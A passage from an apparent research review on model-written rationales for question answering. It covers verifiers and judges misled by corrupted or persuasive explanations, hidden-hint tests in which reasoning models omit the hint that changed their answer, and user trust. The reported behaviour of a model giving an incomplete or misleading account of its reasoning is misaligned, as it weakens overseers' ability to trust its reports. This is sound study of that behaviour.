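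For each question, the verifier received the same passages and proposed answer, along with either no rationale, the original one, a harmless paraphrase, or one of two corrupted versions. To corrupt a rationale, a model either replaced a key name, date, place or relation with an incompatible one or changed the rationale to imply a different answer.

The original rationales barely changed the verifier's accuracy. Its final answers were exactly right for 52.0%, 68.0% and 77.0% of the questions in the three datasets with the rationales, and for 51.5%, 69.0% and 78.0% without any rationale. This is unsurprising, because the verifier already had the evidence and an answer to start from.

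Corrupted rationales had a much larger effect on the verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the one given with the original rationale. Under the neutral prompt, the verifier's only task was to decide whether the evidence supported the answer. The checking prompt added an instruction to check the rationale.

| Dataset and prompt | Paraphrase | Replaced detail | Different answer implied |
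|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, neutral | 2.5% | 17.5% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA, neutral | 0.0% | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, neutral | 0.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| MuSiQue, checking | 4.0% | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| HotpotQA, checking | 1.0% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, checking | 2.0% | 55.0% | 51.0% |

The 14.0% effect fell just short of statistical significance, but the other effects of corruption were significant. Chance variation can't explain them, because repeating the check with identical input under the checking prompt changed only 1.5% of the verdicts. The verifier's final answers changed less often than its verdicts, in 2% to 30% of the questions with a corrupted rationale.

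Whether a corrupted rationale should change the verifier's verdict depends on the prompt. Under the neutral prompt, the verifier judged the answer and the evidence, neither of which had changed, so a false rationale should usually have made no difference. Under the checking prompt, it also judged the rationale, so it should have rejected many more of the outputs with corrupted rationales. It still accepted between 42% and 66% of them.

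### When rejecting a right answer is correct

In one case, the answer was right but the corrupted rationale placed Fiorello La Guardia, a mayor of New York, in Chicago. The verifier rejected the output. This is the correct decision if the user will see both the answer and the rationale, because accepting them would pass on a falsehood. But if the user will see only the answer, the verifier has rejected a correct answer over an error the user would never see.

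A single verdict can't distinguish these situations, so Zhang and Wu also asked the verifier for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the two together for 100 HotpotQA questions. When the rationale contained a replaced detail, the verifier accepted 90% of the answers but only 12% of the rationales. For rationales that implied a different answer, the figures were 84% and 11%. The verifier still accepted all the original rationales and paraphrases, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

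Asking separately also exposed errors that the single verdict had missed. The verifier had accepted 66 of the 100 outputs with a replaced detail, but it now marked the rationale as wrong in 54 of those 66. This improvement takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from one dataset and from deliberate errors generated by a model.

Zhang and Wu had people audit samples of the verdicts. Of 48 corrupted rationales, 42 were valid tests. In 13 of these, the verifier had rejected a correct answer because of its rationale, and in 16 it had accepted the output despite the corruption. One accepted rationale placed the headquarters of Universal Music Group in New York City instead of Santa Monica.

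In a separate audit, a person who couldn't see the verifier's verdicts judged 30 outputs with corrupted rationales. The verifier had rejected 20 of them, and the person agreed in 19 cases. It had accepted the other 10, but the person rejected nine of those or found them unclear. The verifier's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances. However, Zhang and Wu chose the cases to be informative, so these figures aren't estimates of the verifier's general accuracy.

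Errors of this kind also occur without any tampering. Among 100 original rationales, the researchers found 11 that misstated the evidence.

Other verifiers reacted very differently to corrupted rationales on HotpotQA. Qwen3.7-Plus changed between 75% and 77% of its verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 28%. A DeepSeek-R1 model, which reasons at length before answering, changed only 2% to 8%. Zhang and Wu suggest that it may have worked out the support from the passages and largely ignored the rationale. If so, it would be a poor judge of rationales even though it judges answers well.

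### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

A coherent argument for a wrong answer can make a judge more likely to accept it, whereas corrupted rationales made the verifier reject more answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. The judges saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, and only the explanation given for each answer changed.

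GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the explanations. Some were plain justifications written after the answer, some were the reasoning it produced along with the answer, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives the average share of answers that the judges rejected.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
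| Reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion worked no better on average than a plain justification. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, which suggests that explanations made them more willing to accept anything. Cai and colleagues checked this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong, d′, from the general tendency to accept or reject, c:

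d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and R is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily.

Without explanations, the averages in the table give z(W) = −0.19 and z(R) = −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain justifications, z(W) is −0.53 and z(R) is −1.15, so d′ is about 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges become much more inclined to accept answers, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones barely changes. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge separately and found the same pattern, with an average change in c of −0.39 and no clear change in d′.

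Two controls tested whether any text in the explanation slot would have this effect. An explanation with no content about the question made judges slightly more likely to reject (c rose by 0.08). An explanation taken from another question made all 14 judges much more likely to reject (c rose by 0.95 on average). The judges evidently responded to the explanation's content, and its support for that particular answer seems to have made them more likely to accept it.

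Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for a vacuous one. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from being misled. On a set of easy questions, they could answer 93.2% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

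The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 points for the open-source models, but it rose for two of the six proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first, but the benefit varied widely between models.

These effects may differ in size on CSQA, where questions have no image to check. The general problem probably remains, because a judge without an answer key still has to weigh a persuasive text against its own knowledge.

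### What to leave to people

Model judges are best suited to criteria they can check against the text in the prompt, such as which option a rationale supports, whether it discusses the other options, and whether it is relevant. They can also remove very poor rationales before people review the rest. People are still needed to judge whether a rationale contains too much, whether a refutation is convincing, and which of two good rationales is better.

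Sources matter more than human judges for checking factuality, since crowd-workers without sources also rely on memory. A language model given the relevant passages can do part of the checking, especially if it gives separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale. A person should still check a sample of the rationales it accepts.

Trust and usefulness depend on how readers react, so a judge's score for them is only a prediction. Researchers who use such scores have to compare them with real readers' behaviour, and the comparison should include wrong answers. In the study by Cai and colleagues, plain justifications made the judges much worse at catching errors. This barely showed in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points from 58.3%, because they also accepted more right answers.

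## Does a rationale show why the model chose its answer?

When one model explains another's answer, the rationale can't show how the other model reached it. If QAGNN and a rival system picked the same option for different reasons, the pipeline of Mishra and colleagues would send GPT-3.5 the same question, options, facts and answer for both. With the same worked examples and a temperature of zero, GPT-3.5 should then write the same rationale for both systems.

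A model that explains its own answer is better placed to show why it chose that answer, because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation. But in the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, raters found GPT-3's explanations of gold answers just as acceptable for questions it had got wrong as for those it had got right. On its own, GPT-3 had answered 50.8% of the 250 CSQA questions correctly, where guessing would get 20%. Its explanations for the questions it had got wrong contained more new information than those for the questions it had got right (0.3 against 0.0 on a scale from −1 to 1).

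Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may contain relevant facts about several of the options, and that the usual ways of getting an answer from a language model may not elicit those facts. They concluded that its explanations weren't faithful enough for real-world use. The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because GPT-3 received the gold answer each time and never had to explain a wrong choice of its own. A good rationale is therefore poor evidence that its reasons led to the answer, but the experiment didn't test how accurately GPT-3 would explain its own choices.

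### Hidden hints

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own choice by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this design. Its prompts included biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features often changed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. The design lets researchers know one real cause of the answer without understanding the model's internal calculations.

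In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the design to reasoning models. Young reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Most came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and the rest from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a fake answer key listing the option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option.

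Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where a text hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

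The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Another method, which searched for keywords before consulting three judge models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. If a trace mentions the professor but presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning, a keyword search would count it as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for signs that the answer depended on the hint might not.

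A keyword search also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of the final texts meant for users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a rationale in the final text can leave out a cause that the model mentioned in its trace.

The test covers only the planted cause. A trace can mention the professor and still misreport everything else that affected the answer, and most real questions contain no hint. The test also yields nothing when a model ignores the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem", on the assumption that better models will stop following hints. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted option in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs on average.

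### Changing the reasoning text

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four versions of the test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, replace it with meaningless filler, insert a mistake, or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short or replaced with filler, the model may not have needed the reasoning. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, the model may have ignored the reasoning. A paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged because it keeps the meaning.

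*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) applies these tests to OBQA. It removes a third of the reasoning in the first test and uses a second model to write the mistakes and paraphrases. These tests don't work for a rationale written after the answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined two of the changes. They took correct answers that a model had written in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. An altered step might be a claim that the answer is "clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

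| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Within MMLU, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning has more influence when a question is harder for the model. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because two people who checked a random sample found 24% where the automatic labels gave 44%. Even so, 24% is higher than the 15% they found for MMLU.

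DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, rarely followed the altered step. The study can't establish whether it noticed the mistakes. Jia and Mu used a judge model to separate runs in which the tested model corrected the mistake from runs in which it silently ignored it. But among Gemma's runs that kept the right answer, rewording the judge's prompt changed the share of silent cases from 4.0% to 89.2%.

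If a model keeps the right answer after someone alters its reasoning, that doesn't make the original reasoning unfaithful either. Someone who knows that waiters bring the bill at the end of a meal can honestly write that down as a reason, and won't change their mind if somebody tampers with their notes. Jia and Mu accept this point. They measured whether the text influences the answer, not whether it accurately describes the model's calculations.

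Corruption tests can also measure simple copying of a stated answer. Many reasoning texts end with a line such as "The answer is X." *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that corrupting the end of such a text lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 76 percentage points, compared with 4 points when the text had no answer line. The models, which were fairly small, seem to have mostly copied the stated answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that deleting the end of a reasoning text did less damage than inserting a wrong value there, which models often copied.

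Copying may explain some of Jia and Mu's results, since one of their alterations states a wrong answer outright. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because their other alterations to MMLU reasoning, such as a misleading analogy or a denied fact, had similar effects.

### Predicting the model's next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria behind a decision, and so help an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. In their test, a reference model writes the explanations and five predictor models act as observers.

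For example, the reference model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age and type of chest pain, and call the question about this patient a counterfactual. Each predictor sees the first question, the reference model's answer to it, and the counterfactual. It then predicts the reference model's answer to the counterfactual, once with the explanation and once without it. Unlike leakage-adjusted simulatability, this method tests whether an explanation helps predict the answer to a different question from the one it explains.

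The resulting score is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' average accuracy with and without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 0.347

The explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

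The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Every model had a positive overall NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Scores varied widely by subject. Across all models, NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

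In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. But the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to help.

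A model that answers inconsistently is impossible to predict perfectly. The researchers ran the models repeatedly and estimated the highest possible NSG at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the shortfall.

The score also depends on how readily the predictors predict a change. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted one in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations making the predictors less likely to predict a change in general, rather than from information about the reference model's criteria. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the others gained 11 or 12.

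### Does a model know more about itself than other models do?

A positive score could mean only that any sensible explanation helps. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged knowledge of its own decisions, its own explanation should help the predictors more than the replacement does.

| Reference model's family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Difference |
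|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Self-explanations were better in every model family, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's gave more weight to low pay, a junior position, age and education. The next employee was better educated and had been there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer for this employee when given its own explanation, but all five got it wrong when given Claude's.

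But the differences are small. In each family, another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Another model has no access to the reference model's calculations, so most of the gain can't come from describing them. It probably comes from general information about which features matter in such cases. This is the best available argument for rationales like those of Mishra and colleagues, in which one model explains another's answer. However, the substitute explanations came from models that had reached the same answer themselves, while GPT-3.5 sometimes has to justify an answer it would have rejected.

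The small remaining advantage seems to reflect something about the reference model. Access to a reasoning trace doesn't fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had an advantage. The researchers call this an "introspection effect". A less striking explanation is that a model that has learned to give great weight to a short time in a job will show this in both its answers and its explanations, which it could do without observing its own processing.

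### Can faithfulness be measured?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Many of these tests change the question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, a researcher might change "applying for job" to "applying for stressful job". If the model switches from *being employed* to *anxiety and fear*, a faithful explanation should mention the stress.

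Such tests assume that a model reasons in the same way whenever it gives similar answers to similar questions. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its answer. They also dispute the assumption that each part of a question contributes independently to the answer, which would let researchers remove one part and measure its effect. A model may still label the sentiment of a text after researchers remove every word that expresses it. Artificial test questions may also contain patterns that the model can exploit.

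The objection about removed words is less damaging than it sounds. If a model gives the same answer without the words its explanation cites as the reason, that is some evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make this point themselves.

Their other objections apply only partly to NSG. Mayne, Kang and colleagues estimated the effect of inconsistent answers, used real records for most of their tests, and found similar scores of 26.3% to 29.9% with three wordings of the prompt. But NSG still depends on the model applying the same criteria to neighbouring cases. When GPT-5.2 abandoned its principle of inaction, the test couldn't show whether its first explanation was false or whether it used a different principle the second time.

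Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability separately because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They would rather researchers paid more attention to actionability, or whether an explanation helps people make good decisions. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to detect unfaithfulness.

Existing tests also give conflicting results about which models are more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Siegel and colleagues (2025), who inserted single words into the input, found that faithfulness increases with model size. Other researchers found mixed or negative trends. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. A single faithfulness score for a model would therefore be hard to defend. Narrower findings,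 such as the failure to mention a professor whose opinion changed the answer, are easier to defend.

### Factual questions

NSG's main results come from tabular data, so applying them to commonsense and science questions is an inference. Patient records share a fixed set of features, so the criteria used for one patient can be tested on the next. A factual question has no obvious related question that would test its explanation in this way. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what the model believes the bill weighs, which isn't in the explanation. In the study's only test without tabular data, on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B 2.9%.

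In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on facts. They created follow-up questions by several methods, such as replacing "all" with "some", and had two judge models predict the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. However, the judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, which is below chance.

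Explanations written after the answer helped these judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. Other studies found clear differences, but in opposite directions. For the Qwen 3 models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports higher NSG for the explanations shown to users (135 words on average) than for reasoning traces (722 words). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised a judge's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written after the answer.

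The second study by Hong and Roth used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage, so reasoning about one question could contain information relevant to the other. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the judge now correctly predicted that the model would not give a date.

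This kind of help requires little insight into the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. As with the swapped explanations in the NSG study, most of the benefit came from information about the task.

Hong and Roth altered parts of the passage and observed how the output changed to find the sentence that had most affected the model's answer. Naming that sentence helped the judge by 10 to 17 points, much more than the model's own explanation after the fact. For questions with a supporting text, a plain statement based on such a measurement may be a better guide to the model than a fluent rationale.

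Explanations helped people much less than they helped the judge models. In the StrategyQA study, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each round, that difference could well be due to chance. The judge model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with judge models are weak evidence of what people learn from an explanation.

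The participants' average confidence nevertheless rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of this increase may come from seeing each question a second time, but the explanations also gave people new reasons for wrong predictions. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

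## What happens to trust when a wrong answer is rationalized?

People trust a system less after seeing it defend wrong answers, at least when they can tell the answers are wrong. Mishra and colleagues found this in their third study, after two crowd studies that covered only rationales for right answers. They concluded that "faithful" rationalization, by which they mean explaining whatever answer the predictor chose, erodes people's trust in the rationales. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people lost trust in the predictor because it kept getting easy questions wrong.

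### Fifteen questions and a survey

The 22 participants worked at an industrial research lab that specializes in natural language processing, data management and machine learning. Mishra and colleagues recruited them internally because they thought crowd-work platforms were unsuited to a task that required slow, careful reading. An appendix gives the number of participants as 20, but the published agreement percentages match two groups of 11 people who each answered 15 questions.

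Eight of the questions came from CSQA and seven from OBQA. Participants answered each question and could not change their answer afterwards. They then saw QAGNN's prediction and GPT-3.5's rationale for it, said whether they agreed with the prediction, and rated the rationale from 1 (actively misleading) to 7 (helpful). The researchers chose questions so that QAGNN was right about 66% of the time for one group and about 90% of the time for the other.

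After the last question, participants filled in a survey based on Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale for explainable AI. Among other things, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the rationales, the reliability of the rationalizer and how safe they felt relying on it.

Participants agreed with 67.27% of the predictions in the less accurate group and 86.07% in the more accurate one, so agreement closely followed QAGNN's accuracy. The table gives the average ratings.

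| Rating | QAGNN 66% right | QAGNN 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, participant agreed with the prediction (1–7) | 5.89 | 6.29 |
| Rationale, participant disagreed (1–7) | 2.23 | 3.13 |
| Rationale, participant was unsure (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.25 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 2.91 | 4.09 |
| Reliability (1–5) | 1.82 | 3.64 |
| Safety (1–5) | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| Overall acceptability (1–5) | 3.09 | 4.27 |

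Mishra and colleagues report that all of these differences are statistically significant except those for satisfaction and for predictions that participants were unsure about. The rationalizer's reliability rating was half as high in the less accurate group, although the same model wrote both groups' rationales in the same way.

In the first row of the table, participants agreed with the prediction but still rated its rationale lower if the predictor had made more mistakes elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues suggest that reading defences of wrong answers made people doubt the other rationales too. That is plausible, but the difference is only 0.40 on a seven-point scale. Their significance test also assumes independent ratings, but each participant rated 15 rationales. If the researchers ran the test on individual ratings, as seems likely, it overstates the evidence, since one or two harsh raters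 in a group of 11 could account for much of the difference.

Agreement with the prediction mattered far more. In the less accurate group, participants rated rationales 3.66 points higher when they accepted the prediction than when they rejected it. The average rating was 4.71 in that group and 5.95 in the other. If the less accurate group had matched the other group's average ratings when participants agreed, disagreed or were unsure, its overall average would still have been only 5.28. More than half of the gap therefore comes from the less accurate group having more predictions to disagree with.

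### Distrust of the rationales or of the predictor?

Participants in the group shown less accurate predictions seem to have recognized nearly all of QAGNN's mistakes. At 66% accuracy, about five of the 15 predictions each person saw were wrong, or about 55 for the whole group. Participants disagreed with 52 predictions and were unsure about two. The totals are close, though they don't prove that the rejected predictions were the wrong ones. A close match is also likely because the participants were well educated and had just answered the same everyday questions themselves.

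A predictor that gets a third of such questions wrong deserves less trust than one that gets a tenth wrong, so the lower scores may show that people adjusted their trust sensibly. Readers who can't spot the errors may react differently. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction is wrong.

The study also had no group that saw the predictions without rationales. Both groups read rationales for wrong answers, and one group read more of them. Trust might have fallen just as far if QAGNN had given its wrong answers without explanation. An answer-only group at each level of accuracy, like the one in Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, would have helped separate the effect of the wrong answers from the effect of their rationales. Another group could have seen rationales only for right answers, which would show whether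 rationalizing an error reduces trust more than the error alone does.

An earlier experiment with this kind of control suggests that the errors themselves cause much of the loss of trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people decide whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's verdict. Depending on the condition, the classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it gave no explanation, highlighted the words that had determined its verdict, or highlighted random words. The table shows the average trust reported by the 286 valid participants.

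| Explanation | 97% accurate | 76% accurate | 3% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Words that decided the verdict | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Random words | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Trust fell with accuracy even when no explanation was shown. Bad explanations also reduced trust, with random highlights lowering it from 2.6 to 2.2 for the 76% classifier. Highlighted words are very different from a fluent paragraph, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to rationales. But the experiment makes it hard to conclude that the lower scores in the study by Mishra and colleagues mainly reflect what people thought of the rationales.

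Papenmeier and colleagues also found that people's reported trust in a system can differ from how readily they follow it. With the 97% classifier, people who saw no explanations reported the most trust. Yet when the classifier was wrong, they changed a correct judgement to match it in only 6% of the possible cases, compared with 36% for people who saw the deciding words. These percentages are uncertain because such an accurate classifier gave each person only about one chance to be misled, and the researchers call the results of this measure ambiguous. The participants in the QAGNN study couldn't revise their answers, so their ratings don't show whether the rationales would have changed their decisions.

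People may also be less alert outside a quiz. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users in the German-speaking world, found that participants often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. Commonsense questions are everyday questions, and few users write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

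### Asking another model first

Mishra and colleagues responded to the trust study with a safeguard called review-then-rationalize. GPT-3.5 first acts as a reviewer by answering the question itself. Its prompt for this step contains five worked examples with questions, options and answers, but no ConceptNet facts or rationales. It answers five times and the most frequent answer is used, a method known as self-consistency. GPT-3.5 goes on to write a rationale only if this answer matches QAGNN's prediction.

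Suppose QAGNN picks *anxiety and fear* as the result of applying for a job. If GPT-3.5 answers *being employed* in at least three of its five attempts, the system withholds the rationale for *anxiety and fear*. It would do the same if GPT-3.5's majority answer were *increased workload*, because any disagreement is enough. The system therefore gives a rationale for a wrong prediction only when GPT-3.5 makes the same mistake.

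| Dataset | QAGNN's errors | Stopped with one attempt | Stopped with five attempts | Still rationalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 321 | 166 (52%) | 187 (58%) | 134 (42%) |
| OBQA | 155 | 102 (66%) | 110 (71%) | 45 (29%) |

Collecting five answers instead of one stopped 21 more errors on CSQA and eight more on OBQA, but required five times as many queries. The temperature was again zero, so the five answers probably varied little, which may explain the small gain.

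The 134 remaining CSQA errors are more than we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, because the models would then seldom choose the same wrong option out of four. Both models may have learned the same misleading associations, and some of these questions may also have a doubtful gold answer.

### The missing number

A reviewer that guessed at random would disagree with 80% of QAGNN's wrong predictions on CSQA, because four of the five options differ from any given prediction. It would score higher than GPT-3.5, which stopped 58% of the wrong predictions, on the measure that Mishra and colleagues report. But it would be useless, because it would also hold back the rationales for 80% of the right predictions.

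Judging the reviewer therefore requires knowing how many right answers it held back, which is the number of questions that QAGNN answered correctly and the reviewer didn't. Mishra and colleagues don't give this number in the paper or its appendices, although the same test could have supplied it.

Assuming QAGNN's published accuracy of 73.4%, 321 errors imply a test set of about 1,200 questions, with roughly 900 right answers. Without a reviewer, about 26% of the rationales would defend a wrong answer. The table shows the effect of a reviewer who stops 187 of the errors but also holds back some of the right answers.

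| Right answers held back (assumed) | Answers with a rationale | Share of these that are wrong | Share of withheld cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (45) | 989 | 14% | 81% |
| 20% (180) | 854 | 16% | 51% |
| 40% (360) | 674 | 20% | 34% |
| 58% (524) | 510 | 26% | 26% |

If the reviewer objects to 5% of right answers, a missing rationale is a strong warning that the answer is wrong. At 20%, about half of the answers without a rationale are wrong, which is still a useful sign because only a quarter of all predictions are wrong. At 58%, the reviewer objects to right and wrong answers equally often and only reduces the number of rationales. The true rate is probably well below 58%, but the published figures can't establish it.

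QAGNN's published accuracy of 67.8% on OBQA implies about 330 right answers. If the reviewer held back 20% of them, the share of rationales that defend a wrong answer would fall from 32% to about 15%.

The same gap affects the comparison between one attempt and five. Five attempts stopped more errors, but it is unclear whether they held back more or fewer right answers.

### Hiding errors can make a weak system look good

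Mishra and colleagues worry that their own safeguard could lead to fairwashing, the use of explanations to make people trust a biased or inaccurate model. If the system stops rationalizing its worst answers, users may conclude that it rarely makes mistakes. The researchers say this could be catastrophic in medicine, hiring and credit.

In the 20% scenario, 84% of the answers that come with a rationale are right, while QAGNN is right about 74% of the time overall. A user who sees or remembers only the explained answers would overestimate QAGNN's accuracy by about ten percentage points. They would also struggle to spot the 134 remaining errors, since each comes with a fluent rationale and a second model's unstated approval.

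How serious the problem is depends on what the user sees when the models disagree. In the preprint, Mishra and colleagues show the prediction without a rationale. This hides no errors, and users can take the missing rationale as a warning if they know why it is missing. Otherwise, they may think the answer is too obvious to need explaining. The published version also allows for a stock rationale, which seems worse because it would remove that possible warning.

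The researchers suggest telling a human expert about the disagreement, adding a disclaimer to the rationale, or having a stronger reviewer correct the prediction before anyone explains it. An expert can resolve the disagreement, but this takes time. At a 20% rate, about half of the referred CSQA answers would be right. Correcting the prediction makes sense when the reviewer is clearly more accurate than the predictor, but then it is unclear why the system needs the predictor.

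Mishra and colleagues describe a related problem, choice-supportive bias, the tendency of people to talk up an option after choosing it and talk down the rest. A rationale that has to refute every other option has this bias built in, even when several options are defensible. Their preprint proposes writing supporting arguments for different options and checking whether the arguments conflict.

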